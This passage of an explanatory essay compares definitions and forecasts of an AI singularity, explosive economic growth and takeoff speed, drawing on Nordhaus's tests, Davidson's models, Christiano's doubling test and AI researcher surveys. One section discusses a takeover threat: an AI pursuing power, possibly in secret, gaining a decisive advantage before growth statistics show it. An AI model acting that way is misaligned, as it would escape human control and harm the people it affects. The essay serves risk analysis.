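With τ for the number of years left until the date, the fitted formula gives a population of 179 billion divided by τ^0.99. It did well for decades and then failed completely:

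| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7 |
| 2020 | 29 | 8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8 |

Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 *Science* item titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes that population was still ahead in 1994. According to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, population left the curve in about 2000.

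The growth rate showed that the formula was failing before the population total did. By the formula, population should have been growing by about 2.5% a year in 1987 and accelerating. The actual rate was below 2% and had peaked in the 1960s. Population was still above the formula's prediction only because it had grown faster than the formula in earlier decades. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) therefore dates the equation's failure to the slowdown of the 1960s, long before the total fell below the prediction.

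Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that holding population steady would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families. Fertility mostly fell without such measures, as people became richer and chose to have fewer children. Even if the date is moved to 2032 to allow for the margin of error, with the other numbers unchanged, the forecast implies a population of about 30 billion today.

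Von Foerster's forecast that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 was precise enough to fail clearly. Vinge's forecast is harder to judge, because his window runs until 2030 and even then people may disagree about whether greater-than-human intelligence exists.

### The same curve for output

Some economists and forecasters have found a similar pattern in economic output. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the hypothesis that, from the start of farming until the 20th century, the world economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size. This is the equation above with *b* equal to 1. The economist Michael Kremer proposed this hypothesis in 1993.

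David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve of this type to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE. Davidson reports that the curve reaches infinity by 2047. When Roodman's model allows for random variation, its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

Davidson doesn't accept these dates as forecasts, because he thinks the mechanism behind the curve stopped working around 1880. Before then, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Any number of people can use the same idea, so if the world doubled its workers and factories, it could double its output with the ideas it already had. If it also doubled its stock of ideas, output would more than double. After about 1880, richer societies had fewer children, so more output no longer produced more people. Output per person in the leading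 economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year.

Von Foerster's equation assumed that this feedback loop would continue, but it broke down. AI that could do research might restore it, as Karnofsky expects PASTA to do, and growth would then accelerate again.

The historical evidence for the loop is mixed. Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from each other for thousands of years, and found that the larger a region's population in 10,000 BCE, the better its technology in 1500. This fits the idea that more people produce more ideas, though Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Growth was faster during the industrial revolution than Roodman's smooth model predicts, and has been slower than it predicts since 1960. Many economists prefer to explain the industrial revolution as a single step up, in which case the past gives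 less reason to expect another.

Economists have not expected growth anywhere near 30% either. In the survey that Davidson found most comprehensive, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the experts had seen figures only for the 20th century, were not asked about explosive growth, and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

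According to a summary of his work published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson's own probability that AI will drive explosive growth this century is at least 10%. He based this on a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time and a chance of more than a third that explosive growth then follows. He also put at least 25% on the world economy slowing until it doubles only about every 50 years (a growth rate of about 1.4% a year).

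### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. He worked out which other economic figures should change first, so that an approaching singularity could be detected before growth reached that rate.

His central question was whether information technology can replace other inputs to production, such as labour, energy and materials. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If the price of computing halves relative to that of labour, firms with an elasticity of 1.25 use about 2.4 times as much computing relative to labour, so they spend a larger share of their budgets on it. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only about 1.7 times as much and computing's share falls, so computers could keep improving indefinitely while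 becoming less important to the economy.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more effective each year. Growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". By year 80 wages are also growing by 200% a year, even though workers receive a vanishing share of total income. This is a singularity in a looser sense than von Foerster's, because growth keeps speeding up but output is finite on every date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy whose output does become infinite in finite time, because capital produces data and data makes capital more productive, though either effect alone gives only finite growth.

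Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices were falling quickly. Using 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, he found a slight shift in the opposite direction, which lowered growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a strong shift towards such goods would raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industries. He then ran six tests on production:

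1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour should be above 1. The estimates were close to 1, so he called the result ambiguous.
2. Productivity growth should be rising. In the United States it had peaked in the 1950s and slowed greatly since 1970, so the result was negative.
3. Capital's share of national income should be rising. It had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, so the result was positive. But in his simulation growth passes 20% only when this share passes 80%, which on the recent trend would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years.
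4. The stock of capital should be growing faster and faster relative to output. It had been falling slowly relative to output since 1960, so the result was negative.
5. Information technology should make up a rising share of all capital. It did, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, so the result was positive. On the existing trend, however, the share would take more than a century to reach the level in his simulation.
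6. If official statistics were missing rapid progress in information technology, the industries that use it should still show rapid productivity growth. They did not, so the result was negative.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion when the *American Economic Journal* published Nordhaus's paper in 2021.

His dates of a century or more assume that past trends continue in a straight line, which is a strange assumption in a test for a singularity, since a singularity would break the trend. If progress speeds up only after AI reaches some threshold, economic figures from before then would look ordinary. The tests are therefore better evidence that the economy was not already accelerating in 2014 than that it would not start accelerating by 2040.

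The dates are also very sensitive to the first test, the ambiguous one. Suppose capital's share in a model like Nordhaus's has to rise from 40% to 80%. Effective capital per worker then has to grow about 7,800-fold if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2. AI that could replace workers much more easily than earlier machines did would raise the elasticity and could bring the date forward by decades.

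### The figures for 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates these tests monthly. It keeps the tests for productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops the test for the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and the test for unmeasured productivity because the standard accounts leave it out.

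Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise on the way to a singularity, so he counted its slow fall as evidence against one. The lab dropped the ratio, arguing that it would probably fall in the end as each unit of capital produced more and more. If the lab is right, the slow fall was not evidence against a singularity.

The lab has added other measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation, to make twelve in all. On 1 July 2026 it rated them as follows:

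| Evidence of transformation | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in labour productivity; total energy use; two measures of how much of an industry's whole supply chain is capital |

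The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no decisive evidence that a transformation had begun. For each measure, the lab calculates the range in which the figure might vary if its trend had gone flat in 2010, and rates the evidence "strong" if the latest value is in the top 5% of that range. A share can therefore be rated strong without accelerating if it has kept rising at its old pace, as both of the strong measures have. Real interest rates may be more interesting, since an earlier edition still rated them neutral.

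Economic growth remains ordinary. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund projected that the world economy would grow by 3.2% that year, about a ninth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth and close to the average since 1900 given in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021). The lab describes growth in American output as around its historical average.

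Economists disagree about whether a smaller acceleration has started. In February 2026, US statisticians cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, took this as a sign that productivity was finally taking off. If fewer people than first estimated produced the country's output, each produced more on average. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures, though he acknowledged that the effects might come later.

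The lab's July rating for labour productivity was neutral, which favours Slok for now. Official revisions removed about two-thirds of the estimated new jobs for 2025 only after the year had ended, so a forecast about growth needs to specify which revision will settle it.

### Bottlenecks

Many economists doubt that AI could ever produce 30% growth, because production needs several inputs at once and the slowest of them limits the rest. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, expected AI to take about 40 years to automate all remote jobs, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. Even automating all of them would probably not cause explosive growth on its own, since most jobs involve physical work.

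Suppose every product takes 100 hours of work, of which 40 can be done remotely. If AI does the remote work at no cost and the displaced workers move to the other tasks, the same workforce can make 100/60 times as much, or 67% more. If this gain were spread over ten years, annual growth would rise from 3% to about 8.4%, then fall back to 3% unless something else changed. AI would be doing 40% of all work, but growth would not have come close to Davidson's threshold.

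The reply is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the bottlenecks too, by designing and running robots. Nordhaus took this argument seriously despite his conclusion. People have so far kept their jobs because new tasks appear as machines take over old ones. But if machines also did the work of automating tasks, they might automate new tasks faster than people could invent them. He also thought physical limits were less restrictive than they seem, since the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s.

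The smaller the remaining bottleneck, the more output can grow. If people still had to do 1 hour of work in every 100, output could rise a hundredfold before the bottleneck stopped it, enough for about 17 years of growth at 30% a year. So explosive growth requires AI to take over nearly all work, including physical work, and to do so fairly quickly.

### What gross world product leaves out

GWP counts what people pay for, so it can miss some of the benefits of AI. If a patient who used to pay a doctor $100 for advice gets equally good advice from a free chatbot, measured output falls by $100, even though the patient is better off, with $100 to spend on something else. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that statisticians were failing to measure an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley.

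Nordhaus accepted that the statistics understated growth in some areas, such as mobile phones, but pointed out that unmeasured improvements in the tools firms use should appear as higher output of what those firms sell. This argument is convincing for software that helps a factory, but less so for free services that people use at home, because the service is the final product. The Stanford lab plans to add an estimate of such benefits to its tracker. Until then, GWP could understate how much AI has improved people's lives, perhaps by a lot.

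The world could also change profoundly without fast growth. At 1% a year, the economy would grow about 4.4-fold in 150 years. If AI gradually took over government, war and research during that time, the world would be qualitatively different by the end, even though growth never accelerated. Cotra's definition would exclude this case, but Karnofsky's original definition might well include it.

### Events that come before the growth

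Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2020 that gross world product (GWP) is a poor guide for people worried about the risks of AI. They most need to know how long they have before they lose control of events, and he thought this could easily happen before growth accelerated. An AI system, or a small group controlling one, might gain a decisive advantage in weapons, hacking or persuasion while the world economy was still growing by 3% a year.

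A powerful AI could plausibly exist before it had much effect on economic growth, because the world economy is so large. Gross world product is more than $100 trillion a year, so a company that sold an extra $1 trillion of AI services would add at most about 1% to it. An AI that improved itself inside a laboratory for six months would add almost nothing until somebody sold the results. An AI that pursued power might earn money openly, which would raise growth before it gained that power, or it might work in secret without affecting growth noticeably. Annual statistics would also arrive months after the year had ended.

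Kokotajlo's argument doesn't show that Davidson chose the wrong threshold for his own question, which was whether economics gave strong reasons to rule out transformative AI this century. For that question, it doesn't matter whether growth comes before or after the decisive event. But a policymaker who waited for growth to reach even 6% before preparing for advanced AI might wait too long.

Interest rates might signal faster growth before it arrives. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher rates. People who expect a catastrophe also have less reason to save, so a rise in rates would not distinguish a boom from a disaster. The signal would also depend on investors foreseeing either one, and rates rise for many other reasons, such as government borrowing.

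## Definitions of takeoff: how fast change happens once it starts

World growth could reach Davidson's threshold of 30% a year after climbing for forty years, or it could jump there from 3% in a single year. Both cases meet the threshold, but governments would have decades to adapt in the first and almost no time in the second. Definitions of takeoff capture this difference because they are based on how long it takes to get from one stated point to another.

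How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. One forecaster might expect a takeoff of two days in 2070, while another expects a takeoff of thirty years that has already begun.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts the clock at a machine with roughly human-level intelligence and stops it at one that is radically superintelligent. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on the chapter for an online reading group, lists his three categories:

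- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

The duration of takeoff matters because it limits how people could respond. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a MIRI summer programme in 2019, summarises Bostrom's view that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, since people would have time to coordinate and work out how to make AI safe. If takeoff lasted an afternoon, only preparations made beforehand could help.

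*AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses only two categories, soft (years or decades) and hard (minutes, days or months). A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but hard by LessWrong's. A three-week takeoff falls in the gap between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories.

Bostrom also defines crossover, a point between human level and superintelligence after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Grace used Google as an example. If Google made searching 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. Google does use its own products to improve them, but the effect is far too small for crossover.

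Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one because he expected human-level AI to attract money and researchers, and AI to supply more and more of the effort after crossover. Grace set out his argument in ten steps and did not think it held. The step she considered most controversial is that the extra human effort would either cause explosive growth by itself or bring crossover close. She looked for evidence in renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and saw surprisingly little relationship between funding and technical progress. This is only one example, but it suggests that a surge of investment need not speed up progress much.

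### Christiano's test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining the speed of takeoff by growth in world output, not intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Kokotajlo quotes this definition in a historical study for AI Impacts.

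The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Without this rule nearly every takeoff would be slow, because four years of growth that include a year of doubling will themselves at least double output. The table shows how the test works on two paths, with output starting at 1:

| Year | Gradual path: growth | Output | Sudden path: growth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.05 | 3% | 1.03 |
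| 2 | 10% | 1.16 | 3% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.33 | 3% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.59 | 4% | 1.14 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.99 | 100% | 2.27 |
| 6 | 35% | 2.69 | | |
| 7 | 60% | 4.30 | | |
| 8 | 100% | 8.61 | | |

On the gradual path, output more than doubles in four years, from 1.16 at the end of year 2 to 2.69 at the end of year 6. It does not double within a single year until year 8, so takeoff is slow. On the sudden path, output grows by only 14% in the four years before it doubles in year 5, so takeoff is fast.

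Even a slow takeoff in this sense requires the world economy to double in four years, which means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times its present rate. Christiano thought weaker AI systems would already have transformed the world by the time anyone built a very powerful one, whereas believers in a fast takeoff expected the powerful system to arrive while the world still looked fairly normal. He therefore expected large economic changes to come sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

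Kokotajlo looked for times when the economy sped up more abruptly than Christiano's test allows, meaning that world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two, both ancient. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. An earlier doubling, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, was probably also too abrupt. By this standard, the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff. The ancient figures are rough estimates, but the result for later centuries is more reliable, and a fast takeoff would therefore have no precedent in modern history.

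The test measures how abruptly output grows, which may differ from how abruptly AI improves. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, describes an economy in which AI drives only one part. That part might grow steadily for years but remain too small to affect total output until just before it dominates it. A reply to the post shows when this would happen, assuming AI is a perfect substitute for human workers.

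Suppose human output stays at 100. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1, so the total had already grown from 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 50 to 200, taking the total from 150 to 300. The total had grown by only half in the previous four years, from about 100 to 150, so takeoff is fast. In both cases AI output grows at a constant rate, with no sudden breakthrough.

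Christiano's test also needs a rule for a world in which output never doubles in a single year. If growth reached 20% for four years and then fell back to 3%, output would have doubled in four years, but the one-year doubling that was supposed to follow would not have happened. People would disagree about whether this was a slow takeoff or no takeoff.

### Davidson's measure: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

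Davidson considered timing takeoff by how long economic growth would take to accelerate, for example from 5% a year to 30%. This would be easy to measure, but he worried that AI capabilities might increase very rapidly while bottlenecks delayed any effect on output. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he asked instead how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them.

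Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could in principle do remotely, as well as the mental part of physical jobs. For a plumber, that includes making sense of what he sees under a sink, but not turning the wrench.

"Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to reorganise their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they have done so. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task, so a highly capable system that exists in only a few copies would not qualify.

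Davidson calls 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because a single success, such as self-driving cars, might reach it, and 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. Roughly half of world output is spent on labour, so AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year.

His model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train an AI with the quality of the software. If better algorithms let developers get the same result from a tenth of the computing, effective compute has risen tenfold. The calculation has several steps:

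1. **The distance.** Davidson's best guess is that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of them. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.
2. **The speed without help from AI.** Developers can spend more, buy better chips and write better software. Together these would raise effective compute about threefold a year on average, so a factor of 10,000 would take about eight years. A more careful model with additional bottlenecks gives about twelve.
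3. **The effect of automation.** As AI takes over more of the work of improving chips and software, and makes the economy richer, progress speeds up. This cuts the time to about five years.
4. **Uncertainty.** Davidson ran the model many times with different values for its inputs. The median was about three years, with an 80% range from about ten months to twelve and a half years.

The median is below five years partly because the inputs are linked. If human-level AI turns out to be fairly easy to train, it can't require 100 million times today's effective compute. Davidson also allowed that AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

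The results assume that AI can do all cognitive tasks by 2100. The model treats better software as equivalent to more computing and ignores delays in training and deploying AI. To allow for such limitations, Davidson used judgment to widen the range to between about four months and twenty years, and kept the median at three years. A takeoff at the short end would be a political emergency, while one at the long end would take up much of a career, so the median alone is not much of a guide to policy.

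Davidson forecasts a gradual takeoff with no sudden jump, but machines could still take over most of the economy's mental work within one government's term. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

Davidson's measure stops roughly where Bostrom's starts. Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, because so many AI workers would multiply software research more than tenfold. He therefore expected a takeoff of under a year by Bostrom's definition and about three years by his own.

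### Explosions in software alone

In Davidson's model, chips and software improve while spending grows. A software intelligence explosion would need only the software to improve, with AI systems finding better algorithms and running on existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this could happen once AI can do all the research. The answer depends mainly on the returns to software research, usually written *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

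Suppose software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. To double software again, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the research now goes twice as fast. So

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

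| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

A moderate change in *r* can make takeoff several times longer. *r* is also hard to estimate, because researchers have usually had more chips each year as well as more ideas. Better algorithms often come from experiments, which need computing power. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them, and the real returns could be much lower than the historical record suggests.

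When *r* is above 1, the formula, like von Foerster's equation, makes progress infinite on a particular date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that progress could be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. For instance, if successive doublings took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, each would be faster than the last. Ten doublings would take 2.9 years and a hundred would take 5.2, but the total time would grow without limit, so progress would still be finite on any given date.

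The paper also highlights the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. With *r* equal to 2 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling would take only eight days. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months, and a new training method brings little benefit until somebody trains a model with it. Unless AI also shortened training or improved models without retraining them, progress would stop accelerating well before the formula predicts.

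An explosion in software alone could in principle happen inside one company. Forethought expects one that also relied on better chip technology to involve countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that relied on making more chips as well might bring in China and the Gulf states.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo directs, divides takeoff into several stages. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within the single year 2027. The group now forecasts a chain of milestones:

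- An **automated coder** is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- The next milestone is AI that can do all digital tasks, which the group abbreviates to **TED-AI**.
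- The last is **superintelligence**.

The first two milestones are defined by what a company would choose rather than by test scores. But no company will dismiss all its engineers to settle a forecast, so a judge would have to rely on opinions about what a company would do. People could also still be useful after the definition is met. Suppose a company could produce 100 units of software with both engineers and AI, 40 with AI alone and 30 with engineers alone. It would rather keep the AI than the engineers, so the AI is an automated coder, even though dismissing the engineers would reduce the company's output by more than half.

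Estimating when AI will reach these milestones is also difficult. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the group originally extrapolated the length of programming task that AI can complete. Nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder, or even whether any finite length would. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work nine times as fast after two years. Forecasters still have to decide how large a speed-up an automated coder would provide.

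The group's forecasts changed considerably during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

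*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all its forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially. They therefore expected this harder milestone before the date Kokotajlo had given in April for the easier one.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't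 check the estimate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post about their update, agreed that the forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The condition about a slowdown is reasonable, because any forecast of technical progress has to assume something about policy. But it raises the same difficulty as Chalmers's defeaters, since the forecasters and their critics could disagree over whether, say, a two-month pause in training was substantial.

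### One history, several verdicts

Takeoff can also be defined by something other than its duration. For Yudkowsky, the important feature of a hard takeoff is that a single AI quickly outstrips the rest of the world's ability to control it. Robin Hanson disputes that this will happen and expects many projects to advance together, so people often associate him with slow takeoff. Yet he has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, which would be extremely fast by Christiano's standard. Another definition depends on whether AI progress stays on its earlier trend, however steep that trend is.

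Suppose two people agree on this history. AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2027 and all of them at the start of 2031, when both people consider AI human-level. Superintelligence follows six months later. The world economy grows by 3% a year until the end of 2030, by 10% in 2031 and by 100% in 2032. AI abilities stay on trend throughout, and no company is ever more than a few weeks ahead of its rivals.

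| Definition | What it picks out in this history | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Six months from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| LessWrong entry | The same six months | Hard |
| Christiano | Output grows by 20% in the four years before it doubles in one | Fast |
| Davidson | Four years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Slightly slower than his median |
| Yudkowsky | No single AI outstrips the rest | Not hard |
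| Trend | AI abilities follow their earlier path | Continuous |

Two people could agree on every event in a four-year takeoff and still disagree about whether it was fast or slow. One might measure its length by the calendar and the other by economic growth. If the economy doubled every year, those four years would contain as much growth as more than ninety years at 3%. A government that can pass only one major law a year would care about the calendar, while an investor might care more about how many times the economy had doubled.

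Some disputes about takeoff are about more than definitions. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same definition. But people have to agree on a definition before they can tell whether their dispute is only about definitions.

The choice matters especially for recent forecasts, because the world economy has been growing at only about 3% a year. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2027 and world output doubles during 2029. For takeoff to be slow by Christiano's test, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grew 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Takeoff would therefore almost certainly count as fast, even if AI had taken two or three years to get from automated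 coder to superintelligence.

Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, warned in autumn 2026 of a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. Mother Jones notes that such early dates are unusual even among people who worry about these risks. If he is right, his test might never produce a result, because the disaster could come before output doubled over any interval. Kokotajlo had this case in mind when he argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth is a poor proxy for the events that matter most.

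### Whether "human-level" brings back the old problem

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI, so his definition seems to have the same problem as Vinge's threshold, which is that nobody has specified which humans and which tasks count. That choice can determine whether a forecast has already failed. If Chen and colleagues are right that current AI has reached human level, a takeoff of minutes to days is no longer possible, because far more than a few days have passed without superintelligence. Someone who thinks human-level AI must match people at every task would reply that AI hasn't reached that level yet, so a takeoff that fast is still possible.

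The problem is less serious for slower takeoffs. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2035, and people date human-level AI to 2026, 2030 or 2034 depending on their standard. Takeoff would then have taken nine years, five years or one year, all of which are moderate in Bostrom's scheme. His categories are so broad that a disagreement of several years about the starting point need not change the category. But a claim that takeoff lasted two days depends heavily on the standard used, unless AI met every plausible standard for human level in the same week.

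Christiano's test avoids the problem because it doesn't use human-level AI as a starting point. Davidson's measure reduces it. His 20% is arbitrary, but so is the 60 in a car's 0-to-60 time, and people can use either number consistently once they agree on it. But Davidson accepts that it will be hard to tell what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can do, and that the economy keeps creating tasks that did not exist in 2020. Two careful judges might put the 20% point three years apart, which is as long as his median takeoff.

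The choice of starting point matters less if forecasters give dates for several points instead of one. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to automate 10% of cognitive tasks in 2027, 20% in 2029, 50% in 2031 and 100% in 2032. Takeoff then lasts five years from the 10% point, three from the 20% point and one from the 50% point. Readers could use whichever interval mattered to them, and by 2029 they could begin to check whether AI was ahead of or behind the forecast.

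## Survey and forecasting-site questions: how the wording moves the date

Most forecasters answer questions written by a survey team or a forecasting site, and the wording can move their answers by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of what looks like the same event produced dates 69 years apart.

### Every task and every occupation

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey that the research group AI Impacts carried out in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published recently at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers described human-level AI in two ways:

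- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labour** exists when, whatever the occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and at lower cost than people.

In both cases, respondents were asked to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

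This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, and fitting those tasks together is itself a task. A machine that does everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, can do the surgeon's job. So anyone who gives the first event a 50% chance by 2047 should give the second at least a 50% chance by the same year.

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey:

| Round | Respondents | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap in years |
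|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and her colleagues don't know why asking about occupations produces later dates than asking about tasks. "Task" may suggest a short exercise, while "occupation" may suggest a person with colleagues, customers and a licence. The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first probably leads people to give a later date.

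The question about tasks was also the only one that included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Suppose a respondent sees a one-in-four chance that a war or other disaster will permanently end AI research. Under that assumption, she gives the year by which human-level AI is 50% likely. Without it, she has to give the year by which human-level AI would be 67% likely if no disaster happened, because three-quarters of 67% is about 50%. For someone very unsure about the timing, that year could be decades later, though perhaps not 69 years later.

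Some respondents may also have misread the question about occupations. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's instructions told respondents to leave deployment out. If specialists reviewing the survey can make this mistake, busy respondents could too.

Individual respondents may have been consistent even though the group's answers contradict each other. AI Impacts asked only some of the participants about tasks. In 2023, 1,714 people answered that question and 774 answered the one about occupations, so most respondents probably saw only one of the two.

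Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This supports the 24-year estimate from the question about tasks more than the 93-year estimate from the question about occupations. But reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, so 19 years is probably too short an estimate for all tasks.

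AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers it had collected about 21 months earlier, in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and 10% of the recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names.

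These surveys are more useful for tracking changes of opinion than for providing a date. The definition of high-level machine intelligence stayed the same, so wording can't explain why its 50% date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The dates for occupations also moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so researchers expected human-level AI sooner under both descriptions.

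### The same definition, different dates

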